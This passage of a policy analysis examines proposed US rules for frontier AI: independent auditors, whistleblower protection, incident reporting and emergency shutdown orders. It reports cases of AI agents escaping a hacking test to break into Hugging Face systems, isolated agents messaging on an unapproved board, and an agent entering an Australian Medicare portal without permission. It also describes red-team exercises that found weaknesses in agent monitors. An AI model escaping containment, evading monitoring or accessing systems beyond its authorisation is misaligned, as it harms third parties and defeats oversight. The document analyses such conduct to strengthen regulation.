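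In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, and Anthropic prepared changes. The report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold this material (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk*, 2026).

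Direct testing has produced the firmest findings. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, records two three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October, in which staff attacked the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also gave METR their most capable internal models in a pilot, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it marks a removal. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* says the companies could approve which private evidence appeared but had no editorial control.

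Other work came with stricter terms. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Readers of such a report cannot tell what the evaluator would have written without needing approval.

METR's list up to early November includes no audit of how a company divides its computing power. METR has shown that outsiders can find weaknesses in safeguards and in arguments, but nobody has yet shown that outsiders can check whether a company keeps to a compute ration. Such audits may also be too slow for a rule that resets every month. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of why an AI agent misbehaved could take weeks or months.

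### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill text published by Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework. A company that promised little would therefore pass easily. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

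A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), which judges whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill counts precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it also covers models that the company uses only internally. The IVO reports at least every six months to the new Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't hold the report back. The company then has 14 days to set out what it will do, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is adequate. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

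To get a licence, an IVO must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified fall short, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This punishes an IVO for missing a danger, but the developer chooses its IVO, so a cautious one may lose clients to a more lenient competitor. The bill also gives IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury, so losing the licence is the main sanction for careless work.

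Only the rules for the yearly audit explicitly ban payment by results. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflicts of interest to regulation and doesn't specify who pays them, though a company that "retains" an IVO would presumably pay it.

The scheme needs several changes to work as part of a slowdown. A company could keep developing AI at full speed and still persuade its IVO that the benefits outweighed the risks, so Congress would have to tell IVOs to check compliance with the compute ration or waiting period as well. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting an IVO's advice, although it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The scheme would also start late, because officials have 180 days to write the licensing rules and existing companies have a year from the first licence to retain an IVO. If the bill became law in March 2027, a developer might lawfully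 operate without an IVO until autumn 2028.

### Illinois, California and Anthropic's draft

From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists the Illinois act among the state laws that the original FRONTIER Act was intended to displace, so the audits might never have started. Trahan's rewrite would keep the Illinois audits wherever they were stricter than the federal ones.

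A California bill, AB 1405, would regulate the auditors instead. Introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in 2025, it would create a state register of AI auditors, and the agency running it would publish their details and take complaints about misconduct. The register would help officials trace a bad auditor, but it wouldn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

Anthropic's draft federal bill also relies on registration. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department, assess each company periodically, and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator who found such a risk partway through could apparently finish the assessment before the 72 hours began. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when the IVO identifies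 the danger.

| Scheme | Who is assessed | How often | What the auditor judges | Protection of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Large developers | Yearly | Whether the developer followed its own framework | No shared financial interest; pay not tied to the result |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Very large developers | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licence requires independence from the industry |
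| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | From 2028 | Compliance | The audit must be independent |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, by itself | Not applicable | Not applicable | Public register and complaints |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Periodically | Risks from the company and its models | Registration; pay not tied to the outcome |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, voluntarily | Continuing | Risks, incidents and practices | No veto on publication |
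| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, voluntarily | Short pilots | Topics agreed with OpenAI | No redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable |

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Even if companies are banned from paying auditors for a favorable result, auditors still hope to be hired again. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit it and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

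AI auditing already has a similar problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter objecting to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. In a more unusual case, according to a report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

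There is good evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

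Congress could do the same by charging developers a levy and letting the Under Secretary assign the IVOs. Random rechecks would work well for a compute ration, since a second auditor can trace the same chip-hours. They would be much less useful for an estimate of catastrophic risk, because nobody can repeat the measurement.

### Trade secrets

Developers would object that auditors and officials were taking their trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use its test data to evaluate competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality,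 and Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency violated that guarantee. After 1978 companies knew from the statute how the agency might use their data, and those that submitted it anyway had no such claim.

An audit law should therefore state from the start who may see what. Companies might still challenge it, because the Court reasoned that Monsanto got permission to sell a dangerous product in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisins, since selling them is not a special benefit that the government grants. The government would argue that permission to sell a frontier model is such a benefit because the model, like a pesticide, is a dangerous product.

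Confidential inspection is easier to defend in court than forced publication, because the company keeps its secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. A law that forced developers to publish code from their safety research would invite the same kind of challenge, though the exceptions for code that reveals a model's design would help to defend it.

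The FRONTIER Act exempts IVO reports from public records requests and lets companies impose confidentiality rules. But the Trade Secrets Act binds only federal officials. Congress could extend it to private auditors.

### Private auditors and public power

Congress may not give government power to private parties unless officials control how they use it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the 2025 telephone case, and upheld the arrangement because the private company that helped run the fund worked under the agency's control.

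The FRONTIER Act probably doesn't cross this line, since an IVO gives advice and only the Commerce Secretary may issue an order. The AI Futures Project's risk ceiling is more likely to cross it. If a company had to stop whenever the average estimate of several private assessors passed 1% a month, those assessors would in effect decide whether it could operate. Officials could reduce this risk by reviewing the estimates and adopting their own figure, with reasons that a court could examine. This would take time and give a hostile administration a chance to change the number.

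### Too few auditors

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared METR's team to the resident examiners inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks have far more examiners and decades of established procedure. If a slowdown law covered five to ten companies and each needed 30 auditors, it would require 150 to 300 people who could read frontier training code.

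Most people with that skill work for the developers or recently did, and many own shares in them. A strict independence rule would exclude these people, but a lax one would let auditors assess their former colleagues while hoping for a job with them. Requiring auditors to sell their shares and wait a year or two before returning to the industry would be a tolerable compromise, if auditing paid well enough. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough independent IVOs.

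Auditors who work for several developers would also hold competitors' secrets, which would make them a target for attackers. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames. Attackers still stole one of its access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, according to its list of updates, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

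### Whistleblowers

Employees already know what their company is doing, so protecting those who report violations is the cheapest check available. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify a compute ration, if the penalties were harsh. Diverting 7,000 chips would be hard to hide from the engineers who run the scheduler or the researchers who use the results.

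The United States has no general federal statute protecting whistleblowers at private companies, although specific laws protect nuclear power workers and people who report securities fraud. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. It would probably not protect an engineer who noticed that computing jobs were falsely labeled. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence, but it would not protect them from being fired for doing so. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would add that protection.

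OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, auditors learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

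A slowdown statute could protect people who give information to the regulator or to auditors with one sentence: "No developer may dismiss, penalise or sue a person for giving the agency or a licensed auditor information about compliance with this Act, whatever any confidentiality agreement provides." The statute would need to mention auditors because existing federal law does not clearly protect someone who discloses a trade secret to a private evaluator. Since 2016 it has protected people who disclose one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

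## Reporting incidents to the government

An auditor who samples chip-hours could easily miss an accident that lasted an afternoon, so the regulator also needs companies to report accidents. A reporting duty must specify what counts as an incident, who must report it, how soon and to whom, who else may see the report, and what officials may do with it. Most American laws and bills on frontier AI contain such a duty, but its purpose is to inform the government about accidents, and these laws and bills set no limit on development that it could help enforce.

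### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *SB 53* and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. Both list four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.
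- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Three of the four apply only after harm has happened. If spies stole the weights of the world's most capable model, neither law would require a report until the theft hurt somebody.

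The FRONTIER Act, in the bill text published by Rep. Trahan's office, copies this list but drops the conditions about death and injury. A developer would have to report any theft of weights and any loss of control, a term the bill does not define.

The broadest bill is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers to report when a model tries to evade oversight, resist shutdown or enter systems without permission. They would also have to report some dangerous capabilities, such as a strong ability to help with cyberattacks, before anyone had misused them. The bill covers near misses too, but only when luck rather than the company's own safeguards prevented the harm.

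| Law or bill | What counts | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that kills or injures; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
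| New York RAISE Act | The same four kinds | The same developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or basic rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
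| FRONTIER Act | Weight theft; loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce; the police in the 24-hour cases |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Resisting shutdown; hiding from monitoring; loss of control; unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | Companies that offer others a system costing over $100 million in computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it | 15 days | Homeland Security Secretary |
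| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evading oversight; weight theft and credible attempts; dangerous capabilities; automated AI research; near misses | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | Commerce Secretary |

New York has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases. CSIS treats the 72-hour deadline as New York's only one and contrasts it with the graduated deadlines in California and the EU. A short deadline does little to speed up reporting if the countdown starts late. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the countdown starts when the company "becomes aware" of an incident. The FRONTIER Act starts it earlier, when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

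The Kill Switch Act's reporting deadline also fits badly with its shutdown power. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown as soon as she determined that an incident had occurred, but the company could lawfully wait 15 days before telling her about it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 began in a test of whether OpenAI's models could hack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the test prompted models "to pursue advanced exploitation". The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's working systems. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

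California and New York would probably not have required a report. The attack did not physically injure anyone, so unless the damage exceeded $1 billion, only the clause on deception could apply. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved. A prosecutor could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around monitoring. The exception for tests might not help the company, because the test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But OpenAI could still reply that the agents had failed to stay isolated but had not deceived anyone.

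Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but the bill would probably not cover the attack. A reportable incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a structured test. The bill requires red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, to take place in a controlled environment. Officials could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents escaped, but the bill does not require a controlled environment for "other structured testing".

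The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the test used a model OpenAI had not released. The Homeland Security Secretary could extend the bill to unreleased models by rule, since it lets her update which companies and systems it covers. But the bill does not let her change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for tests.

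Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would very likely have had to report the incident. The bill covers unreleased models, and its exception for tests applies only to deception. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI lost control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). This describes the hacking fairly but not the choice of target, because OpenAI had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A definition could settle this: "A developer loses control of a model when the model acts on any outside system that the developer has not authorised it to affect."

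Moran's bill would probably cover the attack as well, if the Commerce Department had designated the model. The bill excludes behavior in a test only if the test alone provoked it, the model is not in public use, and the behavior does not suggest that the model would act similarly in use. OpenAI would have struggled to show the last condition. The attack also fits the EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, but OpenAI could argue that the AI Act did not apply because it had not placed the model on the EU market.

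OpenAI would have met every deadline if it had sent its findings to officials when it made them public, on 21 July. If the clock started on 20 July, the earliest deadline was 23 July, in New York and under the FRONTIER Act. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI understood its own part in it, which is a reason to accept reports from victims too. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all accept reports from the public. But under New York's law and the FRONTIER Act, officials must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's.

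### The Medicare portal

The delay was longer in the Medicare case. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

If these laws and bills had applied and OpenAI had told their regulators on the same date, it would have missed the 72-hour, five-day and seven-day deadlines no matter when in August it learned of the access. It could have met a 15-day deadline only if it had learned of this on or after 26 August.

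Not all the definitions would cover the access. An intrusion into a website rarely causes bodily injury, so coverage in California and New York would again depend on the clause about deception. Moran's bill, which lists unauthorised access to systems, would cover it if the agent had no permission to enter. The EU code would cover it if the breach was serious.

The Kill Switch Act is harder to apply. It defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that broke into the portal to finish a task for its user would be pursuing an intended goal by forbidden means. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system changing its own safety restrictions, but a company could argue that unauthorised access is not one of them.

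A reporting deadline would not have shortened the wait from June to August, because it would have started only when the developer discovered the incident. Federal medical privacy rules deal with this by treating a hospital as aware of a breach from the day it would have found the breach with reasonable diligence. An AI law could do the same: "A developer discovers an incident when it learns of it, or when it would have learned of it by reviewing its agents' logs with reasonable care." Developers would then have a reason to read their logs promptly.

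None of the American laws and bills requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California may pass reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list excludes foreign governments and private companies. Australia could have received a prompt warning only if OpenAI had chosen to give one or American officials had passed one on. A statute could require the developer to warn anyone whose systems its model had entered, unless the police asked for a delay.

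### Breaches of the limit

Under a slowdown, developers would also have to report breaking the slowdown's limits. None of the six definitions covers a company giving 8% of its chips to research when the law allows 5%, or continuing a training run past its licensed size. These violations are not accidents in the ordinary sense, and they may hurt nobody for months.

Moran's bill comes closest. It would require a report if a model had shown, "when unprompted", that it could greatly speed up or automate AI research, and the developer had reason to think this could seriously affect national security or public safety. Congress would need to delete "when unprompted", because developers normally tell their models what to research, so a company could say that everything its models had done was prompted.

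California, New York and the FRONTIER Act already require large developers to send officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the agency agrees to another schedule. A slowdown law could require the summaries to include figures such as the chip-hours spent on research and the age of the models researchers used. Auditors could check these figures each quarter, and it would be easier to prove that a figure was false than that a risk assessment was bad.

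Developers should have less than three months to report actual breaches. At 40% utilization, 100,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 24 hours and about 5 × 10²⁵ in 15 days, which is half of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model. A suitable clause might read: "A developer that exceeds a limit under this Act shall stop the activity at once and report the breach within 24 hours of discovering it."

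### Incidents as a reason to tighten the limit

An incident may also show that the limit is too loose for everyone. If a model has evaded its developer's monitoring, officials could cut the share of chips that companies may use for research from 5% to 2.5% until someone has explained and fixed the failure. The FRONTIER Act has a milder provision that lets the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment of a very large developer after an incident. Reports can also lead to emergency orders.

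An automatic rule would be predictable and hard for officials to misuse, but it could tighten the limit too far. If each incident halved the share, four in a year would reduce it from 5% to about 0.3%. The rule would need a way to restore the share once the developer had fixed the problem. It should also apply only to serious incidents, because developers that monitor their models carefully will find more minor ones.

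The greater danger is that companies would stop looking for incidents. If a company would lose half of its research chips by reporting an incident, its managers would have good reason to call the incident a software fault. Tightening the limit for all developers would help, because the reporting company would not fall behind its competitors. Officials could also impose a larger cut on a company if they learned of an incident from somebody else.

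Moran's bill might prevent both measures. It bars any government from using a report to "regulate", or take enforcement action against, the developer that submitted it. Officials may still use the information to prevent a risk to public safety, and they would argue that a tighter limit does that, but a company whose research share had fallen would call it regulation. A slowdown law that copied this protection should state that officials may use reports to adjust limits that apply to every developer.

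### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation encourages people to report mistakes by protecting them from punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

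The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, grew out of that crash. Pilots and others report their errors to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will not fine him or suspend his licence for it. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots who have committed another violation in the previous five years.

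An AI regulator could copy the separate recipient and the protection from punishment more easily than the anonymity. The system works for hundreds of thousands of pilots, but with five to ten frontier developers, almost any useful description of an incident would identify the company. New York and the FRONTIER Act both provide for yearly public summaries with the names removed. Officials would have to make those summaries vague or accept that readers would guess the company.

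A nuclear plant operator that declares an emergency must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour, and it must report many lesser events within four or eight hours. For many of these events it then has 60 days to send a full written report. A quick notice followed by a fuller report would suit AI too, because finding out why an agent misbehaved can take much longer than noticing what it did. A developer could report what its model had done within 24 hours and explain the cause later.

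The commission's rules also require an operator whose reactor exceeds a safety limit in its licence to shut the reactor down, notify the commission, and wait for permission before restarting. A slowdown law could apply the same rule to a training run that exceeded its licensed compute.

The law could combine the two approaches by making reports compulsory, as for reactors, but waiving the fine for an accidental breach if the company reported it promptly, as for pilots. It should not waive the fine for deliberate breaches. Otherwise, a company could run a forbidden experiment, keep the results, and avoid the fine by promptly reporting itself.

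### Confidential reports and public-records law

Companies will write fuller reports if competitors and hackers can't read them. A report on how an agent escaped also reveals weaknesses in the developer's security. But the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone obtain government records unless an exemption applies.

The Kill Switch Act and Moran's bill exempt reports from both FOIA and state records laws. The FRONTIER Act limits access within the government to people who need to know, but its FOIA exemption covers only material from independent verification organisations. Officials could still withhold an incident report under FOIA's exemption for confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court interpreted that exemption to cover information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under a promise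 of privacy. But officials would have to defend each refusal in court, and the argument is weaker for plain facts about an attack than for a model's design.

Even the FRONTIER Act's limited exemption has a drafting fault. Since 2009, a new statute that exempts records from FOIA has had to cite the specific paragraph that allows such exemptions. The other two bills cite that paragraph, but the FRONTIER Act cites only the section that contains it, which makes a lawsuit more likely. The bill also lets state attorneys general choose to receive incident reports, but it does not protect their copies from requests under state law. Congress could fix all of these problems with one sentence modelled on the Kill Switch Act.

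Keeping incidents secret, however, makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the slowdown is working. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing. A slowdown law could also require officials to publish an account of each serious incident after a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, leaving out technical details that an attacker could still use.

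### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, but courts give the government more room to make businesses disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to mention the court costs, because a state may make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

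In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law requiring licensed pregnancy centers to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion, because the notice was not about the centers' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law closer to AI reporting, which required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give their views on controversial subjects in terms the state had chosen.

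An incident report is much closer to the lawyer's disclosure about court costs than to a company's opinion of hate speech, because it states facts about the company's own system, such as "Our agent entered this server at 3:10 a.m." The report also goes to officials in confidence, whereas California published the social media reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another federal appeals court upheld a duty to report investment holdings to a regulator, partly because the regulator, not the public, was the audience.

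The risk increases when developers have to report judgements. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act require the developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A company might object that this makes it describe its own product as a catastrophic risk. Under Moran's bill, reports would include any known or suspected implications for national security, which are also partly a matter of opinion. It would be safer for developers to report what the model did, when, on whose systems and with how many chips, and for officials to classify the event. Reports that a compute limit was broken would be the easiest to defend, since they consist almost entirely of numbers.

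### Self-incrimination

A company that reports its own breach of a criminal limit gives prosecutors evidence, but it can't refuse to report for that reason. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that this right does not extend to companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it required the president of two small companies to hand over the companies' records even though they might incriminate him, but prosecutors could not tell the jury that he had personally produced them.

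An engineer who has to write a new account of what she did has a stronger Fifth Amendment claim, because the account would be her own testimony. A law that required individuals to report might still survive if it covered accidents in general. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that drivers involved in an accident must stop and give their names, since most accidents involve no crime. But in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), it reversed the conviction of a gambler who failed to register with the tax authorities, because registering would have amounted to a confession. If exceeding a compute limit were a crime, a law that made engineers report their own breaches would look more like the gambling law. Congress should therefore place the duty on the company, which can have someone else prepare the report from its logs.

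Moran's bill protects the wrong party. It bars prosecutors from using a report against the developer that submitted it but not against the developer's employees, even though only the employees have a Fifth Amendment right to refuse to incriminate themselves. An employee who expects prosecutors to use her words against her will say as little as she can to whoever is writing the report. Congress could forbid prosecutors to use an employee's honest account against her, while still letting them use logs and other evidence they obtained independently.

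## Emergency orders to stop or restrict a model

Officials may have only hours to stop a model once they learn it is dangerous. An *emergency order* lets them suspend or restrict the model immediately and hear most objections afterwards. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to a cabinet secretary, while Anthropic's draft bill would give it to a judge.

### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

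Section 8 of the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could therefore cover training and internal research as well as release. It could also restrict only some uses, for example by letting a company keep serving the model to customers but forbidding its own researchers to use it.

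The definition of a frontier model covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company could argue that an unfinished model is not yet a frontier model. In a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that argument would work for at least the first third of training. Congress could close this gap by extending the definition to models that a developer is training or plans to train above the threshold.

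The Secretary starts with a *provisional order*, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. Before issuing it, the Secretary must notify the company and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and, promptly after issuing the order, offer the company a chance to fix the problem.

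The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A provisional order expires after 45 days or a week after the Secretary's decision, whichever comes first, so it ends sooner if the company requests a hearing quickly.

To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a *final order* before the provisional one expires. This requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk that gives facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. Suspending one model for a year would take a final order and three renewals. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets its conditions or the imminent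 risk has passed.

Only the federal district court in Washington can review a final order. It can set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during review unless the judge suspends it. With a narrow exception for some constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final order follows. If the Secretary lets a provisional order expire after 45 days, a court may never decide whether it was justified.

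### How close the harm must be

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". As in the bill's reporting rules, the harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It must come from a single incident in which a model helps with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the harm could come later.

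Courts have read similar words this way in environmental law. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about polluted soil, the Supreme Court said that an "imminent" danger to health has to be a present threat, although the harm may come later. On that reading, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that can already help design a pathogen, even if nobody has used it to do so. But a judge who gave "imminent" its everyday meaning would want evidence that an attack was near.

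Congress could borrow a clearer test from mining law. Federal inspectors can order miners out of a mine if a hazard could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before anyone can fix it. For AI, the Secretary could stop or restrict any model that might cause irreversible harm before its developer could correct the problem.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a broader power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". An order under the bill would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system.

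The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for the order, so a model could stay switched off indefinitely if officials did nothing, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse.

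Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. According to a Politico report relayed by CNA, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set out in the FRONTIER Act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also lists chemical and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft.

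Requiring the government to go to a judge first need not cause a long delay. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a President who believes that a strike or lockout endangers national health or safety can ask a court to halt it for up to 80 days. In 2002, the government asked a judge to reopen the West Coast ports and got the order the same day. But a port closure is easy to prove, while a judge asked to suspend a model might have to decide within hours which of two groups of experts to believe.

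Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they arguably did in June. A slowdown statute should state expressly that section 8 does not limit it. Otherwise, developers will argue that the statute's limits are effectively emergency orders subject to section 8.

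### What a company must be able to switch off

An emergency order works only if the company can carry it out. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down, but it does not mention stopping training. California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping training as well as every copy of the model under the developer's control.

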